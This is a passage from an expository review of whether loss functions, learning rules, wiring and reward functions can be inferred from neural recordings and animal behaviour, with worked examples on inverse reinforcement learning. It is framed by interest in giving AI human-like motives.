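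The analogy with the 9 is imperfect. In the guessing example, the learner learned from the outcomes, but a controversial stimulus appears only after learning is over. Researchers can therefore use it to show that one trained network is a better model than another, but the better one might be better because of its architecture or training data. To isolate the objective, they would need networks that differ only in their objective. In principle, they could also change what an animal sees while it is growing up and test which objective predicts the resulting cortex.

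The range of candidate losses could also be much wider. Mineault and colleagues list ideas from neuroscience that researchers rarely combine, such as sparse coding (representing each image with few active units) and training on blurry or noisy images. Automated searches could test many more losses, and experiments on small networks could give some idea of which ones deserve a large training run. A poster by Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2025), *Contrastive-Equivariant self-supervised learning improves alignment with primate visual area IT*, reports a gain from modifying the contrastive objective. An ordinary contrastive loss trains a network to ignore the changes between two copies of an image, while an equivariant one trains it to represent those changes in an orderly way. If the gain holds across datasets and under stricter mappings, it would be more specific evidence about the cortex's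 objective than a comparison of contrastive and supervised training can provide.

Researchers can also combine networks with interventions on real circuits. This work has gone furthest in flies, helped by a complete wiring diagram, which no one yet has for a mammal.

### How similar are two brains?

A noise ceiling measures how well an animal's responses predict that same animal's responses on another occasion. A fairer standard for a model of the species may be how well one animal's brain predicts another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this comparison routine. Turing's original test requires a machine's behaviour to be indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI version also requires the model's internal activity to differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

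The procedure starts with a measure M of the distance between two sets of responses to the same stimuli. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the animals' responses and Xₘ is the model's, researchers collect two sets of distances:

between animals: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals i and j

between model and animals: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every animal i

The model passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the two sets and the distances in the second set aren't systematically larger. The researcher chooses M, so there are many such tests. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest type of mapping that suits the scientific question, which would help with the problem of interchangeable weighted sums.

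By this standard, some models already do very well, reaching about 90% of the similarity between individuals on common benchmarks for macaque IT and human brain scans. Models of mouse visual cortex reach nearly 90%, and models of the rodent entorhinal cortex also come close to the similarity between animals. A simpler explanation for part of Brain-Score's stagnation may therefore be that models had little left to gain on some datasets.

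This is a good result for the models, but it makes those datasets less useful for identifying an objective. Suppose that one macaque's neurons predict another's with a score of 0.60, and that two networks with different objectives score 0.54 and 0.55. Both networks reach at least 90% of the score between animals, and the difference between them is smaller than the gap between either one and a second monkey. Two monkeys presumably have much the same objectives and differ because of their wiring and experience. A small difference between networks could easily come from the same sources. The most informative stimuli would be ones that produce similar responses across monkeys but different responses across the networks.

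The statistical test also needs more animals than many experiments have. With two animals, as in the 2014 macaque study, there are at most two distances between animals and two between the model and the animals. Even if both model distances are larger than both animal distances, a two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 1/3. The model therefore can't fail the rank test at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result depends on a direct comparison of two averages. Studies with many animals would give the test some statistical power and better show which features of the cortex are common to the species.

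Passing still wouldn't reveal the objective, since networks with different objectives could all pass. Feather and colleagues present the test's neutrality as an advantage, since it doesn't assume that the brain does predictive coding, sparse coding or anything else in particular. Researchers can use the test to see when a dataset has stopped being useful for comparing models, which should help them decide where to record next.

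The dorsomedial frontal cortex would be one place to look. Even the best models match recordings from this area far less closely than animals match each other, so there is plenty of room to distinguish good models from bad ones. But good candidates are hard to find. Mineault and colleagues say that computation outside the sensory and motor areas remains hard to understand, partly because there have been no good artificial models of some of the tasks involved, such as reasoning. For AI safety, filling this gap matters more than improving the match to IT by another percentage point, since even a complete account of how monkeys recognise objects would explain very little about why people care for one another.

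## Can learning rules and wiring be identified from brain data?

Most of the recordings in the previous section came from adult animals, long after they had learned to see. Researchers can also watch a circuit while it learns, or trace its wiring under an electron microscope. If they knew how each connection changes with experience and where its signals come from, they might be able to infer the loss function. Copying the brain's objectives may also require knowing the learning rule and the wiring, because two systems with the same loss can learn different things.

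### Three kinds of learning rule

A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A reward-modulated rule multiplies a similar change by a signal that reaches many neurons at once and reflects how well things went. An error-driven rule gives each neuron its own signal, which indicates whether that particular neuron should have been more or less active. In rough form, the change in a connection's strength is proportional to

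Hebbian: input × output

reward-modulated: (reward − expected reward) × input × (output − usual output)

error-driven: input × this neuron's own error

Suppose a mouse earns sugar water whenever neuron A is active and neuron B is quiet. On one failed trial, both neurons are more active than usual. A Hebbian rule strengthens the active inputs to both, because it doesn't depend on whether the trial succeeded. A reward-modulated rule weakens the inputs to both, because both were unusually active when the trial failed. Over many trials, it can still strengthen A's inputs relative to B's, because high activity in A tends to come with reward and high activity in B with failure. An error-driven rule strengthens A's inputs and weakens B's after a single trial.

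Experiments can test for these differences. Hebbian learning should continue without any feedback. Reward-modulated learning should stop when the broadcast signal is blocked, as it did in at least one experiment, on mouse auditory cortex. Blocking the receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's broadcast chemicals, prevented reward-based learning (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023, *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*). But several different theories predict that reward affects plasticity, so a result like this eliminates few of them. Bredenberg and Savin found that very few theories of what plasticity is for had any experimental confirmation, and then only in narrow settings such as fear conditioning in a sea slug or song learning in birds.

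There are theoretical reasons to doubt both of the rules that use feedback. The best-known reward-modulated rule, REINFORCE, needs only one number from the outside world, but it learns much more slowly as the number of neurons and the delay before reward increase. Error-driven learning is faster but needs much more information. In backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, a neuron's error is roughly the error of the network's output multiplied by the strength of the neuron's outgoing connection. If the output is 2 too low and the outgoing connection has a strength of −3, the neuron's error is −6, and it should fire less. But the neuron's incoming connections are the ones that have to change, and nobody has found a way for the strength of the outgoing connection to be transmitted to them. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem, and have proposed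 several approximations to backpropagation that avoid it.

### Identifying a known rule

It is hard to check a method for identifying learning rules in a real brain because nobody knows which rules the brain uses. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) instead experimented on artificial networks, whose learning rules they had chosen themselves.

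Nayebi and colleagues trained networks with four learning rules. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum steps downhill on the loss and keeps some of its speed from earlier steps. Adam also adjusts the step size for each connection. Feedback alignment avoids the weight transport problem by sending errors back through random connections, and information alignment sends them back through separate connections that also learn. The tasks used labelled photographs, a contrastive objective on the same photographs, sounds, and a set of small images, and there were 22 combinations of task and architecture. Training each combination with all four rules and 12 settings for things like the order of the training data produced 22 × 12 × 4 = 1,056 networks.

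At 21 points during training, they recorded each layer's connection weights, which stand in for the strengths of synapses, and its units' activity, which stands in for firing rates. At each point, they also calculated how much the layer's output changed when its input changed slightly, as an experimenter might by stimulating one neuron and recording from another. They reduced each measurement to summary statistics such as its mean, variance and skew, and kept the 24 statistics that stayed finite throughout training.

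Nayebi and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics, using three quarters of the examples, and tested them on the rest. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The best classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), rarely mistook one rule for another and did about equally well with any of the three measurements. Momentum and information alignment were easy to tell apart even where they reached similar accuracy, so the classifier wasn't simply detecting which networks performed well. When the classifiers made mistakes, they mostly confused momentum with Adam, which differ more in step size than in direction.

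The random forest also worked nearly as well on architectures that weren't in its training data, but it did less well on new tasks. It did worst when it was trained on networks that had learned from labels and tested on contrastive ones, or trained on deep networks doing large tasks and tested on shallow networks doing a small one. The signature of a learning rule therefore seems to depend somewhat on the loss, which is a problem for any plan to identify the brain's learning rule first and its loss afterwards.

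Real experiments are noisy and measure only a few of the neurons. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues added noise and discarded most of the units in networks of one architecture, trained with the two more biologically plausible rules, feedback alignment and information alignment. Activity remained the most useful measurement for telling the two rules apart, and several hundred units, about as many as electrodes commonly record, seemed to be enough. The weights were informative only when the measurements were very clean, so imaging synapses might be a poor strategy unless the images are good.

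A few measurements spread widely over training were also more useful than the same number taken close together, and a classifier trained on one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds. Standard recordings from adult monkeys therefore seem particularly unsuitable for identifying learning rules. Nayebi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kunin and others, who found that time-averaged activity from IT in adult macaques couldn't be used to separate many classes of learning rule, even with the architecture held fixed.

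The study is encouraging about experiments that nobody had yet done, but its classifier could choose among only four learning rules. Given recordings from a brain that used a fifth rule, it would still have named one of the four. The study left out pure Hebbian learning because it tends to fail in deep networks. It also left out the slow rules that randomly vary weights or activity and keep what works. All the networks also had a loss function that someone had written down, whereas it is uncertain what loss function the brain has, if any.

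### Rules from real animals

With real animals, researchers usually assume a family of learning rules and test which one fits the data best. Lim, McKee and colleagues (2015) did this for the inferior temporal cortex in *Inferring learning rules from distributions of firing rates in cortical neurons*. Familiar images produce a lower average response there than new images do, but a broader spread of responses, as Lim and Brunel (2017) summarise in *The interplay between synaptic plasticity and firing rate adaptation sharpens response dynamics with visual learning*. A rule that only strengthened connections would have trouble producing the lower average.

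Lim, McKee and colleagues assumed that the change in a connection's strength is one function of the input neuron's firing rate multiplied by another function of the receiving neuron's rate. They inferred the second function from the two distributions of responses and found that it was negative at low rates and positive at high ones. An image that already drives a neuron strongly would therefore come to drive it more strongly, while the many images that drive it weakly would come to drive it even less. This explains both the lower average response and the wider spread.

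However, the result depends on the assumed family of learning rules. *Manifold transform by recurrent cortical circuit enhances robust encoding of familiar stimuli* describes a network model that produces the weaker response to familiar images under both a general Hebbian rule and the BCM rule, in which the threshold between weakening and strengthening synapses shifts with the neuron's recent activity. The timing of responses may be a better test. *Mechanisms underlying sharpening of visual response dynamics with familiarity* raises the question of whether rules that explain the change in selectivity can also explain why responses to familiar images become sharper in time.

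Behaviour can constrain learning rules even without neural recordings. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020) followed mice as they learned to report which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. They estimated how each mouse's policy changed from trial to trial, and divided the changes into noise and a part that a given learning rule could explain. The plain REINFORCE rule accounted for only 30% of the mice's updates on average. Adding baselines, which are fitted values for the level of reward that counts as neutral, raised this to 92%.

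Extra parameters make a good fit easier, so the 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The fitted values are perhaps more interesting, because they imply that the mice's policies did not move in the direction that would most increase expected reward. A researcher who assumed they did would have inferred the wrong reward function from the changes in policy.

Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024) assumed less about the rule in *Model Based Inference of Synaptic Plasticity Rules*. They let the change in a connection's strength be a flexible function of its current strength, the activity on each side of it and the reward. They simulated learning with this function and adjusted it until the simulation matched the data. The method recovered known rules from simulated data. When they applied it to fruit flies choosing between odours that sometimes brought a reward, they found a forgetting term,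 under which learned associations actively fade. A model with this term predicted the flies' choices better than earlier models did. But the evidence for the term is behavioural, and a fly that was losing interest might look the same in such a model as one whose synapses were weakening.

Flies store these odour associations in the mushroom body, where Kenyon cells, which represent odours, connect to output neurons that influence whether the fly approaches or avoids an odour. Dopamine neurons act on those connections. This is one of the best-mapped learning circuits, yet *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic of the Drosophila Early Olfactory System* (2026) reports that modellers still disagree about what triggers changes in the connections. In some models, a connection changes when its Kenyon cell and output neuron are active together. In others, a dopamine signal controls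 the change, and a third group requires both. Modellers also disagree about whether the dopamine signal represents reward itself or an error in predicting it.

### Teaching signals in dendrites

The mouse with neurons A and B is close to a real experiment. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of four or five neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, which earned a reward, and activity in the other group turned it away. The researchers chose the reward function, so they knew which neurons should become more active and which less. In ordinary learning, such as learning the piano, nobody knows this for any individual neuron.

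All six mice learned the task. Over the following days, the neurons that turned the pattern the wrong way became less active, while the helpful ones stayed as active as before. To look for teaching signals, Francioni and colleagues examined the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input. Feedback from other parts of the cortex tends to arrive on the far branches, and sensory input nearer the cell body. The researchers measured activity in both places and calculated how much larger or smaller the far signal was than expected from the near one.

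When the pattern moved towards the target, the far signal was larger than expected in the helpful neurons and smaller than expected in the unhelpful ones. When the pattern moved away, the relationship reversed. This held in every mouse. A single broadcast signal would have shifted both groups in the same direction, so the result is good evidence that feedback can be specific to a neuron's role. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT's news office in 2026 that broadcast signals work but are inefficient because all the neurons get the same one.

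The signals were weak, though. A decoder using the dendritic signals could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time and predict success before it happened 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, the neuron-specific signals disappeared and learning worsened. Activating these cells dampens the far dendrites generally, so it may have disrupted something besides a teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they are just part of ongoing computation. The signals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling, while classical backpropagation uses the error itself.

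If similar signals appear in natural learning, they would show which way feedback is pushing each neuron, a big advance on knowing only what the neuron responds to. The signals still wouldn't reveal the objective, because many objectives can push the same neurons in the same directions.

### Why an update doesn't reveal the loss

Bredenberg and Savin prove a version of this point that applies even to perfect measurements. Let W be a circuit's connection strengths and L(W) its loss. If the strengths W* minimise L, they also minimise any increasing function of L, such as 10L or e^L. So observing a circuit's final connection strengths can't determine which of these functions it was minimising.

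Watching it learn doesn't help. A small change ΔW lowers the loss when

(gradient of L) · ΔW < 0

which means that the change points at least partly downhill. For any smooth function σ whose slope is always positive, the chain rule gives

gradient of σ(L) = σ′(L) × (gradient of L)

Since σ′(L) is positive, multiplying by it doesn't affect the sign of the first expression, so any small change that lowers L also lowers σ(L).

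On its own, this ambiguity is nearly harmless for someone who wants to copy the objective, since a system that fully minimised σ(L) would reach the same solution as one that fully minimised L. The ambiguity is also narrower than it might seem. For any single outcome, squared error is an increasing function of absolute error, but the two led to different guesses (4 and 2) in the first section's example. This is because the errors were squared before the learner added them up, whereas the proof is about functions of the total.

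Knowing a loss only up to an increasing function is a bigger problem if the brain has several losses. Suppose one loss is w², which favours a setting of 0, and another is (w − 1)², which favours 1. Minimising their sum gives w = 0.5, but if the second loss counts three times as much, the answer is 0.75. A researcher who had identified each loss separately, but only up to such a function, couldn't tell which value the animal would settle on. The proposal to give AI human-like motives has the same problem, because people who are equally familiar with self-interest and concern for others can differ greatly in how they balance them.

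Some ambiguities go beyond rescaling. Take two losses that are not increasing functions of each other:

L₁ = w₁² + w₂², with gradient (2w₁, 2w₂)

L₂ = w₁⁴/2 + w₂², with gradient (2w₁³, 2w₂)

At weights (1, 1), both losses have gradient (2, 2), so an update observed there fits either one. At (2, 1), the gradients are (4, 2) and (16, 2). If the learner moves directly down the gradient, an update there would show which loss it is minimizing, because the first weight would change either twice or eight times as much as the second.

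But this works only if the researcher knows that the learner steps straight downhill. Suppose strong connections change more slowly, so that the first weight's step is divided by w₁². A learner reducing L₂ would then change its first weight in proportion to 2w₁³/w₁² = 2w₁, just as a straight-downhill learner would on L₁. The two learners change their weights in the same way wherever w₁ isn't zero, so no number of further observations could distinguish them. An experimenter could instead deliver the same teaching signal to weak and strong connections and compare the changes. This would provide evidence about the learning rule that doesn't depend on a guess about the loss.

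*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) proposes to find a neuron's objective by guessing losses, calculating the gradient of each, and comparing it with the synaptic changes in a detailed simulation of the neuron. The inspiration is Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule with a correction that stops connections from growing without limit. Its precise objective is to find the direction in which the inputs vary most. The thesis doesn't carry out the plan, which assumes that synapses follow a gradient. Beniaguev admits this assumption may be false.

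There is also a smaller problem with the comparison, which Beniaguev suggests could be as simple as an inner product. At (2, 1), a learner following L₁ makes a change proportional to (−4, −2). The inner product of this change with the negative gradient of L₁ is 16 + 4 = 20, but with that of L₂ it is 64 + 4 = 68, so the wrong loss scores higher just because its gradient is longer. Comparing only directions fixes this, but the wrong loss still has a similarity of 0.94 out of 1, so rejecting it would take fairly clean data.

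Bredenberg and Savin recommend thinking in terms of families of objectives, and remark that committing to one member reflects "the predilections of the theorist, not the system". Even a family can mislead, because an apparent objective may be a by-product of another. For example, some theorists thought that certain synapses change to keep excitation and inhibition in balance, but the balance may result from a circuit learning to predict its input. Some families do seem distinguishable, however. Supervised and unsupervised learning can change activity in different ways, which is one reason Nayebi and colleagues had trouble with new tasks.

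### What a wiring diagram leaves open

A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, removes one large unknown. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The connectome didn't include properties such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, so they fitted those by training the network to detect motion in videos. The training used no neural recordings, yet the model's predictions for individual cell types agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

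Unlike most of the task-driven networks in the previous section, this one has an architecture taken from the animal. But Lappalainen and colleagues chose the objective rather than inferring it, and the training probably represents evolution more than learning by the fly. A natural next step would be to train networks with the same wiring on several objectives and see which network best predicts the neurons' activity.

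This won't always work. For example, a connectome might show that neuron A connects to B and B to C, but not how strongly each connection acts. If the task requires C to respond six times as strongly as A, the two connections could multiply the signal by 2 and then 3, or by 3 and then 2. Both versions do the task perfectly, but B responds differently in each, so a single recording from B would show which is correct.

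In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in large networks. They took a "teacher" network and trained a "student" with the same connections but unknown neuronal properties. Sharing the teacher's wiring and task was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory helps choose which neurons to record.

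More recent fly models lack the same physiological data. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) built a mushroom body from measured synapse counts, with 5,177 Kenyon cells, and trained it on sixty odours in sequence, each randomly assigned as good or bad. Seven parameters had never been measured, so the researchers tried 200 combinations of values and compared the real wiring with artificial alternatives. In the range that imaging data support, the model with the real wiring learned poorly. Real flies learn odours well enough, so either the model lacks something important or the researchers have misinterpreted the imaging data, and their test can't distinguish these explanations.

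In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model of Drosophila*, Asis (2026) added learning to a model of the whole fly brain. The model could learn from punishment, but Asis couldn't test learning from reward because, at the synaptic strengths used, the taste of sugar didn't activate the dopamine neurons that signal reward. Sugar is a basic reward, and the connectome presumably contains the pathway from its taste to these neurons. So even a complete connectome may not be enough to determine what an animal finds rewarding.

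The situation is much worse for mammals. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring diagram of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, together with recordings from roughly 75,000 of its neurons, which is the combination that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory requires. But a cubic millimetre cuts off the connections that arrive from elsewhere in the brain, and they may carry many of the teaching signals. The circuits that matter most for motivation, such as those in the hypothalamus, lie well outside it. A connectome also shows one animal's wiring at only one moment, so it can't show how the connections change.

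### Does a copy need the rule and the wiring?

A loss function usually doesn't determine everything that a system learns, because many solutions have the same loss. Engineers may therefore also need to know the brain's learning rule and wiring.

Take a learner that judges how friendly people are from two cues:

prediction = w₁ × smile + w₂ × warm voice

In training, a smile and a warm voice always occur together, each with a value of 1, and the right answer is 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero for any two weights that add up to 2. Starting from (0, 0), a learner that steps straight downhill ends at (1, 1). If the first connection changes three times as fast as the second, the learner ends at (1.5, 0.5). A learner whose architecture has no input for voices ends at (2, 0). All three have zero loss in training, but for a smile with a cold voice (values 1 and 0), they predict 1, 1.5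 and 2. The third learner therefore gives a smiling stranger with a cold voice the same score as a real friend.

Studies of real and simulated circuits suggest that such differences matter in practice. In the mouse vision networks from the previous section, the split into two streams depended on the architecture as well as the objective. Asis tried two learning rules on the same fly wiring. Under the first, dopamine only weakened synapses, and the simulated fly got stuck after one cycle of unlearning and relearning. Under the second, dopamine that arrived before the odour strengthened them, and the fly completed all four cycles. This is one model by one independent researcher, but a fly that can't revise an old fear will behave differently from one that can, even if both learned the fear equally well.

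More varied experience reduces the problem. One training example with a smile and a cold voice would have determined w₁, and the first two learners would then have agreed about everything. The learning rule therefore matters most in situations unlike those in training. But no amount of experience would let the learner without voice input tell the stranger from the friend.

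## Can reward functions be inferred from behaviour?

Behaviour is much easier to record than synapses, and an animal's choices should provide some information about its goals. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to infer goals from choices. This is easiest when the experimenter controls the exact consequences of each choice, as in experiments where people try to hit a target.

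### What a miss costs

Suppose that a machine adds an error to each of a woman's shots at a target. Four shots in five land 1 cm to the left of where she aims, and the fifth lands 4 cm to the right. The errors average zero, so to minimise squared error she should aim straight at the target. To minimise absolute error she should aim 1 cm to the right, because four shots in five will then hit the target exactly. More generally, if a miss costs her |error|^α, with α above 1, she should aim m centimetres to the right, where

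((4 + m) / (1 − m))^(α − 1) = 4

This gives m = 0 for α = 2, m = 0.32 for α = 1.75 and m = 0.71 for α = 1.5. Her final aim therefore lets an experimenter work out α.

In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert used this idea in a pointing task. They controlled how skewed people's errors were and inferred the loss from how people's average aim shifted. The loss rose roughly with the square of the error for small errors but more slowly for large ones, so an occasional wild miss influenced people's aim less than squared error would predict.

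The shape of the loss for very large errors is harder to determine. *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* describes a tracking task with skewed noise, in which the responses of 24 people again fell between the predictions of absolute and squared error. Three more flexible formulas fitted better than either, and about equally well. One was a power of the error, like the formula above, and another was an inverted Gaussian, which levels off for large errors. If α is 1.5, an error ten times as large gives a loss about 32 times as large, but on the flat part of an inverted Gaussian the loss hardly grows. An engineer who wanted to give a machine the human loss would need to know which formula is right, especially if the machine could make larger errors than anyone made in the experiment.

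The loss also seems to depend on the feedback people get. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, asked people to reach for a target without seeing their arm, and shifted a cursor sideways from the hand's true position by a random amount drawn from a skewed distribution. People who saw where the cursor went compensated for the mean shift, as squared error predicts. People who learned only whether they had hit the target compensated for the most common shift, which maximises hits. People who got both kinds of feedback compensated for the mean, so they hit the target less often than they could have, even though they were paid for hits. So there may be no single loss for reaching movements. The last group's behaviour is also some evidence that the brain has losses that instructions and small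 payments don't easily override.

Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, reanalysed data from five tasks: throwing bean bags, producing a force, reproducing a time interval, sliding pucks and cycling a given distance. In all five, the best-fitting loss treated overshooting and undershooting differently, and in four it included the effort of the movement. But in the force and puck tasks the data may not fully separate effort from belief. Someone who pushes too weakly may dislike effort, or may expect the required force to be low. Niehues and colleagues suggest separating the two by varying how clearly people perceive the stimulus, because a clearer stimulus makes people rely less on their expectations but doesn't change the effort of pushing.

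### From a policy to a reward

Researchers know the target in a pointing task, but when a mouse wanders around a maze, they have to infer what it is trying to reach. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated a general form of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning: given a policy and a description of where each action leads, find a reward function that makes the policy optimal.

Suppose that a mouse at a junction can reach food in one step or water in two, and always goes for the water. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the corridor itself has no reward, the mouse's choice is optimal when

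0.9 × (reward for water) ≥ reward for food

Water could be worth 1 and food 0, or water 100 and food 89. Both could also be worth 0, since a mouse with no preference might still go to the water.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the calculation for a whole maze. Let r be the list of rewards for all the places, v the list of their values, and P the table of probabilities that the mouse, following its policy, goes from each place to each other place. A place's value is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the mouse goes next, so

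v = r + γPv, which gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

Here I is the identity matrix. Now let Pₐ be the table that would apply if the mouse took some other action a. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better places on average, which means that for every a and in every place

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹r ≥ 0

These inequalities are linear in r, so a computer can easily check whether a candidate reward satisfies them. Unfortunately, any reward that is the same everywhere satisfies them, including r = 0.

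Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the possible reward functions. They preferred those that make the observed action better than the next best one by a wide margin, and they penalised the total size of the rewards, which favours solutions with zero reward in most places.

These preferences can affect the inferred rewards more than the behaviour does. Suppose that the mouse's behaviour stays the same and that the rewards for food and water must lie between −1 and 1. Without a penalty, the widest margin comes from giving water 1 and food −1, which would mean that the mouse finds food unpleasant. With a penalty of 0.95 per unit of reward, water gets 0 and food still gets −1. If the researcher rules out negative rewards and lowers the penalty to 0.5, water gets 1 and food gets 0.

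The method can still work well when its assumptions suit the problem. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent with a known reward in a 16 × 16 grid. The recovered reward had a similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and a random guess would score about 0. The best actions under the recovered reward matched the agent's in 94% of the squares. This was a favourable test, since the method was given the agent's policy for all 256 squares and the exact probabilities of where each action led, which is more information than anyone has about an animal.

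### Allowing for bad choices

Under Ng and Russell's conditions, one poor choice by the mouse is enough to rule out its true reward. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with probabilities. In their maximum-entropy version, when actions have certain outcomes,

probability of a trajectory ∝ e^(total reward along it)

where a trajectory is a whole sequence of places and actions. If three routes have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the mouse takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A researcher can also run this backwards. If a mouse takes one route 80 times and another 20 times, the first has a higher total reward by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

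To infer the rewards in a whole maze, the researcher starts with a guess and calculates how often a mouse with those rewards would visit each place. The researcher then raises the reward for places the real mouse visits more often than predicted, lowers it for places the mouse visits less often, and repeats the calculation until the predicted visits match the real ones. Many probability distributions over trajectories would produce this match. The exponential formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which is roughly the one that assumes least beyond the data.

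Economists independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures and point out that they explain apparently random choices differently. The economists assume that people choose optimally but know things the researcher doesn't. On this view, a commuter who takes the slower road has a reason the researcher can't see, such as a parcel to deliver. Assuming that she sometimes makes careless mistakes can give the same probabilities, so her choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

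This doesn't matter much if the aim is to predict ordinary choices. For example, any reward that ranks routes correctly is good enough for recommending them. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred reward improved global route quality by 16–24%.

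### Worms and mice

In 2018, Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to *C. elegans*, a worm that associates food with the temperature at which it grew up. They tracked worms on a surface that was warmer at one end, and inferred how the worms valued different temperatures and rates of change in temperature. Fed worms headed for the familiar temperature and also moved along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms moved away from the familiar temperature, and their strategy depended only on the temperature, not on how fast it was changing. The worms' reward function therefore seems to depend on whether they have been eating.

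A mouse's goals can change much faster. Several groups have analysed the same recordings of ten thirsty mice, which spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. One location supplied water, but a mouse could collect it at most once every 90 seconds. A single fixed reward for each location describes this behaviour badly, because a mouse that has just drunk walks away from the water.

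In 2022, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues let the reward drift over time:

reward of a place at time t = w₁(t) × map₁(place) + w₂(t) × map₂(place) + …

Each map assigns a fixed reward to every location, and the weights change smoothly. The method found maps that people could interpret, and the researchers hoped it would help engineers design biologically inspired rewards for artificial agents.

In 2025, Jingyang Ke and colleagues proposed SWIRL, a model in which the mouse switches abruptly between a few reward functions. The chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, and the rewards can depend on where it has recently been. Tracking history this way takes much more computation, because with 127 locations, a history of two has 127 × 127 = 16,129 possible combinations.

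Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead used a small recurrent network, which can learn how much history matters. They allowed three reward functions and labelled them by where they drew the mouse: "water", "home" (the entrance) and "explore" (no clear destination). The model predicted new stretches of behaviour better than SWIRL did, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. If those are averages per move, the model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

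Sheng and colleagues also tested the model on a simulated agent that was more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. The model identified both of the agent's goals and roughly when it switched between them. This shows that the model can detect switching when it happens, but not that the mice switch. A mouse that cared only about water would also leave after drinking if it had learned that the water takes 90 seconds to come back. Its reward function would stay the same while its situation changed, but the model doesn't include the time since the last drink as part of the situation. Thirst raises the same problem. Someone who wants to copy the innate reward needs the rule that relates a drink's reward to thirst, and a list of times when the mouse was in "water" mode is only indirect evidence of that rule.

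Some of the inferred goals may also be steps towards other goals. When Sheng and colleagues applied the model to recordings of people operating a robot arm, it divided them into four phases, which they labelled approach, grasp, carry and idle. They take this as a sign that both animals and artificial agents switch between discrete intentions. But a person who moves a pan from the stove to the sink wants the pan in the sink, and has no separate desire to grasp things. Similarly, "home" could be a drive, or a mouse could go there for some further reason that the maze data don't show.

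It is also unclear whether animals have separate modes. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) models behaviour in a mouse maze and other settings as a changing blend of shared components, several of which can be active at once. Blending components and switching between separate modes can both describe an animal's behaviour reasonably well, and both give researchers parts they can name.

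### Social rewards

Social rewards matter most for AI safety, but they are harder to infer because each animal's best action depends on what the others do. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) introduced a method that infers a separate reward function for each animal in a group. From recordings of animals foraging together, the method inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, both for being in particular places and for interacting with each other.

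The method requires an assumption about what each animal expects the others to do, and Zhang and colleagues assume that these expectations match the others' actual behaviour. The method then estimates the outcome of each action an animal could take by averaging over the others' likely actions, and searches for rewards that make the animal's actual choices score higher than the alternatives.

Suppose one animal follows another to food. It may like company, or it may have learned that the other animal is good at finding food. The first would be a social reward of the kind people want to give an AI, while the second is an interest in food plus knowledge of how to find it. An experimenter could tell these apart by putting the food somewhere only the follower knows about and seeing which way it goes. Recordings in which the leader always ends up at the food can't be used to tell them apart, however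 many there are.

Zhang and colleagues write that they are looking for a reward function compatible with the behaviour and don't claim to recover the true one, because rewards in games like these are not unique without further assumptions.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Suppose a corridor has three places in a row, A, B and C. At A and B, an animal can move forward or stay, and the trial ends at C. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for entering C. Being at B is then worth 1, being at A is worth 0.9, and the animal should always move forward.

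Reward shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, changes the rewards without changing the best policy. It gives each place s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for going from s to s′:

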